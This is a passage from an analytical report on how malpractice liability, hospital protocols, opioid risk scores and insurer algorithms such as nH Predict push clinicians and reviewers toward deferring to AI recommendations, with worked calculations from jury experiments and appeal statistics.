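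Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a successful replication, and the four groups ranked in the same order as in the original study. But the advantage of following the AI shrank from 1.22 points to 0.42, about a third of its earlier size. This might reflect changing attitudes to AI or differences between the samples. Either way, the later figure is a better guide to how a jury would respond today.

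The 2023 study also covered Germany, where the opinion that matters is usually a doctor's. In the study, 248 physicians at four university hospitals judged the case as medical experts. They gave the doctor who followed the AI a rating of about 6 whichever dose it recommended. Their rating was 5.79 when the doctor rejected advice to give the higher dose and 5.31 when the doctor rejected advice to give the standard dose. So once the AI had recommended the higher dose, these physicians did not seem to mind that the dose was unusual. The 1,358 German laypeople in the study put more weight on standard care and less on the AI.

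Every group average except one was above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant thought that even a doctor who overrode the AI had acted defensibly. The ratings are an imperfect guide to verdicts, because participants heard no expert witnesses. Most real claims also settle before a jury hears them, although both sides settle with a likely verdict in mind. Hindsight complicates the comparison too. Every patient in these stories came to harm, so the AI had been right whenever the doctor rejected it and wrong whenever the doctor followed it. Participants judged doctors who ignored correct AI advice more harshly than doctors who followed incorrect AI advice, but they might have been just as hard on a doctor who ignored a colleague's correct advice.

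### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults for a yes-or-no judgment, which makes the results easier to relate to verdicts. Participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. Some were told that the radiologist had used no AI, some that the AI had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the results for the brain bleed.

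| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| the radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| the AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| the AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| the AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Compared with no AI, the share of participants who sided against her rose by about 17 points when the AI had caught the mistake and fell by only about 6 when the AI had missed it too. The study used five versions of each of two cases, so each percentage probably came from around 130 people, and a 6-point difference could easily be chance. The evidence that contradicting a correct AI hurts a radiologist's defense is therefore much stronger than the evidence that agreeing with a wrong one helps it.

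Bernstein suggests that people imagine AI "gets everything perfect", and that learning its error rates corrects this. Participants who knew the error rates were more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted the AI, so a defence lawyer would want a jury to hear how often the program is wrong. But disclosure doesn't necessarily make overriding the AI legally safer than following it, because it also helps radiologists who follow it. It cut the share of participants siding against a radiologist who had agreed with a wrong AI from half to a third. The 72.9% who sided against a radiologist who had contradicted the AI would also have to fall to a third for the two radiologists to be at equal risk.

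The penalty also depends on how the radiologist reached her decision. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of a study Bernstein and colleagues published in Nature Health in March 2026, used the brain-bleed case again with 282 new participants. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. Doctors then give a blood thinner, which worsens the bleed and causes irreversible brain damage. In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then with it, and missed the bleed both times.

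When the radiologist did one reading, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) decided that she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she did two. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the 53% is close to the result without any AI in the earlier experiment.

The study didn't investigate why. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but the radiologist in the story had rejected the AI's flag. Participants may have thought that two readings showed more care. They may also have found an honest mistake easier to believe if the radiologist reached her view before seeing the flag. It is unknown whether two readings would help her if the AI also missed the bleed.

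### What an override costs on average

The brain-bleed figures allow a rough estimate of when a radiologist protects herself by giving in. Suppose that she and the AI disagree, and let *q* be the chance that the AI is right. If she overrides it, she makes a harmful mistake with probability *q*, and a jury then finds against her with probability 0.729. If she follows it, she makes a harmful mistake with probability 1 − *q*, and a jury finds against her with probability 0.50, because the AI was wrong too. Overriding costs her more when

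0.729*q* > 0.50(1 − *q*)

which is true when *q* is above 0.50/1.229, or about 41%.

If both mistakes would harm the patient equally, following the AI is better for the patient only when *q* is above 50%. Between 41% and 50%, the radiologist lowers her legal risk by adopting an answer that is more likely to be wrong than her own. Suppose the AI has a 45% chance of being right in each of 1,000 disagreements, and every injured patient sues. If she always overrides the AI, 450 patients are harmed and she loses about 328 cases. If she always follows it, 550 patients are harmed but she loses only 275 cases.

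This is a calculation that the experiment did not test, because no juror read about a doctor who gave up a correct view. The 50.0% comes from jurors who read about a radiologist who, like the AI, missed the bleed. They might have been much harsher if she had seen it and then deferred to the AI.

The calculation also combines two different kinds of disagreement. The 72.9% applies when the AI flags a bleed and the radiologist sees none, and the 50.0% applies when the AI gives an all-clear. In either case, one of the two possible mistakes is a false alarm, which the experiment did not ask about. If jurors found against only 25% of radiologists who raised a false alarm, a radiologist who saw no bleed would be safer following the AI's flag whenever it had more than about a 26% chance of being right. A radiologist who saw a bleed would be safer accepting an all-clear only if it had more than about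 a 67% chance of being right. Liability would therefore push radiologists towards reporting a bleed, whatever the AI recommended.

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to. He says that patients face anxiety and follow-up tests as a result.

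Reading the scan twice nearly removes the tilt toward following the AI. Replacing 72.9% with the 52.9% from the later experiment raises the break-even point to about 49%. However, a radiologist who writes down her own answer first creates a record of any correct answer she later abandons. No juror has judged that situation, but lawyers could use the record against her.

### Choosing whether to consult the AI

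Dai and Singh's *Artificial Intelligence on Call* presents a mathematical model of a doctor who, unlike the radiologist discussed so far, can decide whether to ask for the AI's advice. The doctor chooses between a standard and a nonstandard treatment without being certain which one the patient needs. She cares about the patient, but also about her income and the risk of a lawsuit. She earns a fee for using the AI and can still ignore its recommendation.

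In the model, the doctor often consults the AI when she is confident and avoids it when she is uncertain. A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Suppose she means to give the nonstandard treatment whatever the AI recommends. Consulting it earns her the fee, but it hurts her in court if the patient needed the standard treatment and the AI recommended it. If she is 98% sure of her choice and the AI is right 90% of the time, the chance of this is 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%. If she is only 80% sure, it is 18%. She may accept a 1.8% risk for the fee but not an 18% risk.

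The same calculation explains another of their results, that greater accuracy can discourage doctors from using an AI. For the doctor who is 80% sure, raising the AI's accuracy from 70% to 90% increases the chance of a damaging contradiction from 14% to 18%, because a more accurate AI is more likely to have been right when she was wrong.

Dai and Singh also find a middle range in which the doctor is fairly sure of the right treatment and doesn't need the AI, but consults and follows it to reduce her liability. This is the closest their model comes to institutional overreliance. Their term "overuse" covers both this behavior and consulting an AI for the fee and then ignoring it, which wastes money but involves no deference.

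Under the current liability rule, giving standard treatment protects the doctor, and either side can use the AI's recommendation as evidence. Under a proposed alternative, the AI's recommendation becomes the standard of care, so the doctor is liable for harm if she departs from it and never liable if she follows it. Neither rule is better for all patients, because moving to the alternative makes doctors consult the AI more appropriately for some patients and less appropriately for others.

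The model also includes an insurer that pays for the AI only when the doctor follows its recommendation. This payment rule reduces needless consultation in the model, and the insurer prefers it. It also gives doctors a financial reason to agree with the AI, which would be a drawback wherever their own judgment is better.

In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns*, Dai says the main result is that doctors use AI, and even overuse it, "when they expect it to agree with their assessment." He and Singh derived this from assumptions about what doctors want, not from observing doctors. The result also depends on doctors being free not to use the AI. If a hospital runs it on every scan, a radiologist can't prevent it from creating evidence that might contradict her, so she can avoid a contradiction only by agreeing with it. Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images.

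### Could courts come to require deference?

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that malpractice law itself will push doctors to defer to AI. Once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better than human diagnosis, they write, existing law will require it as the standard of care. A doctor who overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong will then have rejected the best available method, and will struggle to find an expert to defend her.

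At that point deferring would be good for the individual patient, since by assumption the machine is better. Froomkin and colleagues worry about overreliance later on, because doctors who stop diagnosing for themselves may lose the skill to notice when the machine's performance declines, for instance because the patients have changed. They therefore want to change the standard of care to require doctors to keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

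Their prediction faces several obstacles. The respectable-minority rule protects doctors who stay with older methods, perhaps for many years. Acceptance of AI will also be uneven. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, expects AI to change the standard of care "in certain subspecialties, in fits and starts", depending on how many doctors use it.

Berz objects that a doctor who declines to defer to a statistically superior AI is not negligent for that reason alone, because courts ask what it was reasonable for a human to understand and act on in the circumstances. An AI's average accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy for an unusual patient, and a doctor usually can't see how the system reached its answer or whether its training data included similar patients. Courts have long been reluctant to decide individual cases on population statistics, for example when judging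 whether a contraceptive pill caused a particular woman's illness. Berz also cites research in which hospital prediction models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

Berz does accept that a duty to use or rely on AI can arise, provided that an institution has validated and endorsed the system and doctors have enough information to judge its output. Berz therefore disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues partly about what triggers the duty, because they require only superior performance and Berz requires these conditions as well.

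Her position would protect a doctor who overrides an opaque system that the hospital is only trying out. It would give less protection once the hospital has formally adopted the system and trained its staff to use it, because much of her test is then met. Much like a doctor who departs from a guideline, one who departs from an endorsed system may also have to give reasons that a doctor who complies would not, so agreeing with the system could be less trouble even for a doctor who would win in court.

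Professional bodies haven't settled the question either. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, asks whether a surgeon would be negligent for following flawed AI advice, or for ignoring advice that was potentially better than her own judgment.

### Cases, insurers and makers

By 2024 no American court decision had directly addressed how using an AI system changes a doctor's standard of care. In 2026 Tacconelli and colleagues still explained that they had invented a case because real ones were scarce. A doctor deciding whether to override an AI therefore has to guess how a court would judge that choice, and advice from her insurer or hospital may influence her guess more than legal doctrine does.

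The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, told Physicians Practice (*Tech at warp speed*, 2026) that malpractice law does not clearly divide responsibility among the doctor, the health system and the AI's maker. It said doctors carry the main legal risk for now because they make the decision and sign the record. Its first recommendation is that doctors get patients' informed consent when using AI and let them decline. It also tells doctors to check AI-written notes carefully, and expects hospitals to vet their tools, train staff and keep proper documentation.

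This advice covers consent and supervision, and it does not include agreeing with the AI. Premiums and exclusions could affect doctors' decisions more directly. An insurer that offered a discount for using an approved system, or refused to cover injuries that followed an override, would give doctors a financial reason to defer to the AI even if no court had ruled on the issue. An insurer could also discourage deference by requiring doctors to record their own reading before they see the AI's.

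The makers of AI systems have so far been harder to sue in the United States, partly because the doctor whose involvement is supposed to make the system safe also shields them from liability. Courts have mostly treated decision-support software as a service rather than a product, reasoning that it only makes recommendations and a doctor decides. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a medical device can also usually meet its duty to warn patients by informing the doctor, who must then interpret the information and pass it on.

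Federal regulation gives makers of AI devices limited protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked state-law claims about the safety of a device that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Nearly all AI devices have taken an easier route, which requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a device cleared that way. Simon expects many such claims against AI makers.

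The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault, but withdrew it.

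Making it easier to sue AI makers should help injured patients and give companies a reason to test their systems properly, but it may not make doctors more willing to override those systems. If a doctor follows wrong advice, the patient can sue the maker as well, and the doctor may end up sharing the cost or avoiding it. If she overrides correct advice and the patient is harmed, she faces the claim alone because the software worked. Some surgeons in focus groups run by the law professor Sara Gerke wanted manufacturers to share responsibility when a surgeon has properly followed the AI's output. That seems fair to the surgeon, but it would make disagreeing with the AI riskier by comparison.

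A maker can also accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, whose system detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for it and accepts liability for injuries it causes. If other companies did the same for advisory systems but paid only when the doctor had followed the advice, following it would become even safer for her. Covering reasonable overrides as well would leave her freer to use her own judgment.

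## Hospitals and clinics: how consulting the system becomes routine

A hospital can make an AI system hard to avoid without deciding that its doctors must follow its advice. Managers buy the software, technicians connect it to the electronic health record, and someone switches on an alert. Later, a committee may write the alert into a protocol, require doctors to explain overrides, and ask a manager to audit the explanations. Each step may be reasonable, but by the end a doctor has to consult the system and justify departing from its advice.

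Many US states require doctors to look up a patient's prescription history before prescribing opioids, and the lookup often also displays a computed risk score.

### A database check that brings a score with it

A prescription drug monitoring program, or PDMP, is a state database of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. Doctors can use it to see whether a patient is getting opioids from several prescribers at once. In 2018, Pew Charitable Trusts counted 41 states that required prescribers to check the database in certain circumstances, which vary by state. According to PDMP TTAC's *Mandatory PDMP Use*, a guide from a federally funded training centre, Arkansas prescribers must check it every time they prescribe a Schedule II or III opioid, such as oxycodone, and the first time they prescribe a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. There are exceptions, such as for drugs given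 during surgery.

In many states the results page also shows scores from NarxCare, a commercial product made by Bamboo Health. Its Overdose Risk Score runs from 0 to 999 and is meant to indicate the risk of accidental death from an overdose. Published counts of the programs that use NarxCare differ. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, count 44 of the 54 state and territorial programs, while *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* gives 52. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, refer to statewide integration in "over 20 states". The counts may measure different things, such as whether a program has bought the software or has made it available to every prescriber.

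In a state that requires doctors to check a patient's prescription history and uses the software, they have to open a page that shows a score, even if the law mentions only the database.

### From purchase to audit

The table follows the opioid score through an imagined clinic that takes every step.

| Step | Who decides | What departing from the advice costs the doctor | What evidence the clinic asks for |
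|---|---|---|---|
| purchase | the state program | nothing yet | none, because the score comes with the database |
| place in the record | technical staff and the record's supplier | ignoring a number on the screen | that the connection works |
| default alert | a clinical committee | an extra click each time | how often the alert appears |
| protocol | department heads | breaking a written policy | that it fits existing guidelines |
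| override field | department heads | a written justification | that doctors fill it in |
| audit | managers | questions about her record | the share of overrides with a reason |

The clinic in the table never checks whether patients do better when it uses the score. A real clinic might check, but none of the six steps requires it.

Hospitals choose most of their other software themselves, though often from a supplier they already have. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% of American hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their electronic record. Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey hospital system, has a stricter process in which each proposed tool needs an executive sponsor, a case for its value and a risk assessment covering 12 areas, according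 to Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification*. The head of the consultancy that helped develop the process says that "the business case matters as much as the risk case", so a tool could pass partly because it saves money.

Putting the score in the electronic record saves doctors from logging in to a separate website. By late 2024, 49 of the 54 prescription drug monitoring programs had taken steps to connect with health records, information exchanges or pharmacy systems, according to PDMP TTAC's *PDMP Policies and Capabilities* (2024). Many also offered automated alerts or other risk features.

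A protocol sets out what the doctor should do about a score. A guide on the website of Nevada's program, Nevada PMP, links ranges of the Overdose Risk Score to suggested actions. For scores from 450 to 650, it suggests considering a prescription for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Above 650, it also suggests reviewing how the patient uses the drugs. If several prescribers or pharmacies are involved in unsafe prescribing, the guide advises the doctor to discuss this with the patient and consider contacting the other prescribers or using a program that limits the patient to one pharmacy.

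These are mostly suggestions to "consider" something, and none amounts to refusing the prescription. A clinic could turn them into requirements, for example by demanding a second doctor's approval for any opioid prescription when the score is above 650. The doctor would then have to break her employer's rules to act on her own judgment, and a patient's lawyer could cite the broken rule if something went wrong.

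An override field that requires a reason only when the doctor disagrees with the system adds to the effort of disagreeing. If the system recommends cutting a dose, she can accept and move on to the next patient, but she has to write a paragraph to keep the dose unchanged. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that the pressure to be productive can turn decision support into "decision substitution", in which clinicians adopt recommendations with little or no assessment of their own. Requiring a reason for either decision would remove the difference in effort, though it would take more of everyone's time.

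Auditing only the override field misses the mistakes that the alert causes. Suppose a protocol tells doctors to cut the dose whenever the alert appears. It appears for 100 patients, 75 of whom are in no danger. The doctors override it for 20 patients and cut the dose for the other 80. At least 55 of those 80 patients had their dose cut because of a false alarm, but the audit covers only the 20 overrides. To find the unnecessary cuts, a manager would have to review a sample of the cases in which doctors complied.

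### How well the scores predict

Bamboo Health is inconsistent about what its Overdose Risk Score is for. McElfresh and colleagues found that the company's marketing materials describe the score as a way of "raising awareness" and not a basis for clinical decisions, while its user guides recommend specific actions for particular scores. This inconsistency makes it hard to define a successful test of the score.

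The few public studies of the score, which covered patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan, found it somewhat predictive of opioid-related harm and about as good as simpler checklists of warning signs. None tested whether using the score improves patients' health. In 2023 McElfresh and colleagues wrote that the score had "never been clinically evaluated".

*Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2021) tested a different NarxCare number, the Narcotic Score, more directly. It compared the score with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use among adults collecting opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies. Given a random patient from the higher-risk group and another from the lower-risk group, the score would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score and the questionnaire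 agreed on whether a participant was low-risk in about 69% of cases. The score rated 17.2% of participants as moderate or high risk when the questionnaire rated them low, and 13.4% as low risk when the questionnaire rated them moderate or high.

Cochran and colleagues nevertheless report 86.5% accuracy and recommend the score as a first screening step. Their figure appears to count the 17.2% as successes because those patients reported more disability and worse pain, and so needed attention for another reason. That is fair if a high score leads the doctor to ask about pain, but if she refuses opioids because of it, the score's mistakes harm the patients in the most pain. Bamboo Health presents the study as validation of NarxCare, but the study didn't test the Overdose Risk Score or whether either score predicts overdose deaths.

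Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the Overdose Risk Score from the company's technical documentation, using California's monitoring database and a large set of insurance claims. The company reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that 75% of flagged patients go on to have the predicted outcome. The rebuilt models achieved between 0.01 and 0.32. The company's figure could still be right, because Wang and colleagues had to predict addiction treatment or opioid-related diagnoses instead of overdose deaths, and the company may use steps it hasn't published. Outsiders can't tell what explains the gap because key parts of the model are secret.

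Even if the company's figure is right, it might not hold in a clinic. The company trained the model on about 5,000 people who had died of an overdose and 500,000 who had not, so about 1 in 100 had died. If it measured precision on a similar mix, the published figures imply that the score flags about 57% of the people who die and wrongly flags about 0.2% of the rest. Suppose a state uses the score on 100,000 patients, of whom 1 in 1,000 will die of an overdose (an invented rate). It would flag 57 of the 100 who will die and about 193 who won't. Its precision would fall from 75% to about 23%, only because deaths are rarer in this group.

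### How prescribers and pharmacists respond

Most of the evidence is about the database as a whole. Research collected in Drug Policy Facts' *Research on Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)* suggests that requiring prescribers to check it reduces opioid prescribing, but the findings on fatal overdoses are inconsistent. A drop in prescribing can mean fewer dangerous prescriptions or fewer that patients needed. The studies also can't isolate the effect of the score, since a doctor might prescribe less because of the score, the prescription history, or the inconvenience of checking.

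McElfresh and colleagues cite research showing that some clinicians use monitoring data to justify refusing a prescription or dropping a patient from their practice, and they expect some to use the risk score in the same way. A pharmacist who sees a high score may also decline to fill a prescription that the doctor considered carefully. Wang and colleagues write that there are mounting reports of patients being denied pain treatment because of the scores, particularly in marginalised communities. These reports show that the harm can happen, but they don't establish how often it does.

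Fear of blame probably makes prescribers more cautious, since an overdose is more likely to set off an investigation than untreated pain. To learn how much the score changes decisions, a state could show every prescriber the prescription history but randomly choose which prescribers also see the score. It could then track overdoses, pain and access to treatment among both groups' patients.

### When a protocol is worth having

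Without a protocol, a busy doctor can dismiss a useful warning. She may also show selective adherence, taking the warning seriously only when the patient already looks suspicious to her. A rule requiring her to offer the same help to everyone above a certain score leaves less room for prejudice and forgetfulness.

The US Veterans Health Administration's opioid tool, STORM, estimates a patient's risk of overdose or suicide-related events, shows the patient's risk factors and suggests measures based on clinical guidelines. Under the protocol for one study of the tool, clinicians were to review the cases of patients in the highest-risk group. STORM's developers tested its predictions on over 1.1 million patients, almost everyone who received an opioid prescription from the agency in 2010. Researchers then used randomised designs to study its effects on patients' health, and they had something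 definite to test because they had chosen in advance which decision they wanted to influence.

A protocol that requires everyone to act on a model's score can also spread the model's errors more consistently, because individual clinicians have less chance to correct them. McElfresh and colleagues report that STORM predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white, and that its developers had updated it only once.

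The action a protocol requires matters as much as the accuracy of the score. In the example above, 57 of the 250 flagged patients would die without help. Offering naloxone to all 250 would reach those 57 and do little harm to the other 193. Refusing opioids to all 250 could leave many of the 193 in severe pain, and might not even protect the 57 if they turned to illegal drugs. The score could therefore justify a strict rule about offering naloxone without justifying any rule about refusing opioids.

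### How many hospitals use AI and test it

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023. Chang and colleagues found that 86% of hospitals in larger systems used it, compared with 37% of independent ones. Hospitals most often used it to predict inpatients' risks, but billing was the fastest-growing use. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals also used generative AI in their records in 2024. These figures are probably out of date, and the American Hospital Association's 2026 survey again includes questions about AI.

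Most hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it. Chang and colleagues report that 82% had checked at least some models for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 79% had evaluated or monitored some after introducing them. Fewer hospitals do this for most of their models. Everson and colleagues found that 46.7% of hospitals using predictive models did all three for most or all of them, and 32.6% did none of the three for most of their models.

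Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and they reported on their own practices. The survey also provides little evidence about overreliance, because it covered the models and not the clinicians who use them. A hospital that tests all its models may still not know whether they improve its staff's decisions.

### Guidance from accreditors and regulators

In June 2026 the Joint Commission (2026), which accredits most American health systems, launched a certification in the responsible use of AI. It covers how a hospital governs and monitors its AI, manages data, reduces risk and bias, and trains staff. It does not cover individual products. The certification is voluntary and does not require hospitals to buy AI or clinicians to consult it.

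In July, Hackensack Meridian became the first health system to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. In TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*, its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, said that the federal government relies on the commission's accreditation when it decides which organisations can take part in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. The AI certification has no such role, but if the commission made the certification's standards part of ordinary accreditation, few hospitals could ignore them. Even then, hospitals would have to govern any AI they used but would not be required to use it.

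The American College of Radiology launched an accreditation program in December 2026, according to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026). The program will evaluate how radiology facilities deploy, govern and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027.

The Food and Drug Administration decides which software needs its review before sale, but that review would not oblige doctors to use a product. Wang and colleagues argue that opioid scores have escaped review even though, under the agency's own guidance, software that produces a risk score for a disease is a medical device. Doctors who see a score on a state website might reasonably but wrongly assume that a regulator has checked it.

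Clinicians are adopting AI without being required to. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey of 1,342 physicians, 81% said they used AI in practice, up from 38% in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*. In Physicians Practice's *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (2026), two lawyers predict that juries and medical boards may come to expect AI-assisted care, and that medical records will show whether clinicians questioned or overrode the AI's advice, and why. They name no board that has adopted such a rule. For now, a doctor's own hospital is more likely than a medical board to require an explanation for an override.

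## Health insurers: algorithms in coverage decisions

A doctor who follows bad advice harms her own patient and may be sued for it. A reviewer at an insurance company has usually never met the patient, and following bad advice to refuse treatment saves her employer money. The insurer may never learn of the mistake, because most patients don't appeal.

Much of this reviewing is for prior authorization, the approval that a doctor or hospital must get from an insurer before it will pay for a treatment. It is routine in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government-run Original Medicare. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to KFF, a health-policy research organisation. In 2026, 95% of their members are in plans that require approval for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which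 provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Original Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023, so an insurer can save a lot by refusing some stays and shortening others.

### How a prediction becomes a denial

Suppose an 85-year-old woman breaks her hip, and the hospital asks her insurer to cover rehabilitation in a nursing facility. The insurer's software compares her with past patients and estimates that she will need 17 days. The insurer approves the stay and passes the estimate to its case manager. At this point the estimate is harmless, and may help the case manager plan the patient's return home.

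An estimated length of stay starts to limit a patient's care if the insurer judges the employee handling her case by how closely stays match the estimates. If the estimate is 17 days, the employee has a reason to look for signs that the patient is ready to leave as day 17 approaches. The employee sends the case to a doctor who works for the insurer, and he signs off on a file that already recommends ending coverage. The patient can then appeal, pay for the care herself or go home.

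Even an accurate estimate can lead an insurer to stop paying too early. If half of similar patients need more than 17 days of care, an insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would cut that half off too early. The harm also depends on whether the insurer applies the target to every stay or to the average across an employee's caseload, since only an average lets the employee offset a 25-day stay with a 9-day one. The estimates may also perpetuate earlier denials. If some past patients left only because an insurer stopped paying, the software bases its estimates partly on stays that were too short.

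### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

In spring 2022, 91-year-old Gene Lokken fractured his leg and ankle in a fall and went to a skilled nursing facility to recover. UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, stopped paying after about two and a half weeks, against his doctors' advice, according to a later lawsuit. His family paid up to $14,000 a month until he died about a year later. Healthcare Dive reported that his estate and the family of another deceased patient sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023.

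The lawsuit is about nH Predict, software made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The software compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment. The newsletter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, which is about four hours on a 17-day projection. It reports that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

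If that account is right, this was a direct form of institutional overreliance, because an employee who thought a patient needed another week would have risked discipline for acting on that judgment. No court has yet decided whether the account is accurate. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. Its Optum division describes the software as a care-support tool and says qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary under Medicare's guidance. Both sides could be partly right, since a physician can sign every denial and still see mainly the cases sent to her because of a target.

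In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the plaintiffs pursue claims that UnitedHealth had breached its contracts and its implied duty of good faith, but he dismissed their other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the surviving claims depend on UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court may therefore decide the case on whether physicians really made those decisions, without ruling on whether nH Predict's estimates are accurate.

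On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, some dating back to January 2017. They cover analyses of nH Predict, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and the membership of its internal AI review board. UnitedHealth must also produce performance reviews and pay data for the care coordinators and medical directors who handled these cases. Those records could show whether employees who departed from nH Predict's projections received worse reviews or lower pay, which would be the best available evidence on whether the company's incentives caused staff to defer to the tool.

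UnitedHealth objected to producing records from before July 2019, when nH Predict came into use. The court rejected the objection, partly because a Senate subcommittee had found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The older records would provide a baseline. The increase is a serious warning sign, but UnitedHealth brought in a new contractor at the same time, so the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed.

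The plaintiffs want to recover part of their premiums, arguing that a policy is worth less if software replaces the review that the insurer promised. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing to challenge a price that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs object in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, that UnitedHealth missed the deadline for new defences by over a year. By October UnitedHealth had filed a new answer to the complaint, but the court had not yet decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action.

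### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The best-known figure from the lawsuit is nH Predict's alleged 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base it on their claim that over 90% of patients who appealed had their denials reversed. They also cite a KFF analysis in which members appealed only 0.2% of denials.

These figures barely narrow down the error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. If every appeal was decided correctly, 18 of those 20 denials were wrong. But nobody has checked the other 9,980, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

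The denials that patients appeal may differ from the rest. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. A hospital might send a missing record that supports the claim, or the insurer might decide that the case isn't worth contesting. But some patients with strong cases are too ill or too tired to appeal, so the reversal figures don't include their wrong denials.

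To measure the software's accuracy, researchers would compare the days of care it projected with the days needed by all the patients it assessed, including those whose care the insurer covered in full. Even a 90% error rate among denials would not measure that accuracy, because it would leave out the fully covered patients.

Federal figures on nursing facilities are more informative, because more people appealed. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for nursing facility admission in June 2024 at 19 insurers, which covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members (PALTmed, 2026). The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

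Of every 1,000 denials, 180 were appealed and 171 were reversed. If the reversals corrected mistakes, between 17% and 99% of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were also mistaken. Even the lower figure is troubling, since each of those 171 patients was trying to get into a nursing facility after a hospital stay. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some people medically necessary care, and expressed concern about the denials that nobody appealed.

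NaviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers' own staff and 9% for other contractors. These figures imply that it issued about 58% of all denials. Insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials, and if people appealed its denials as often as everyone else's, the reversal rate for the rest would have been about 92%. Very high reversal rates therefore aren't peculiar to naviHealth and may have more to do with how insurers handle first reviews. This weakens the argument by LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, that the 97% rate is evidence that naviHealth's algorithms get decisions wrong. The inspector general's figures also concern admissions, whereas the Lokken case is about when coverage should end.

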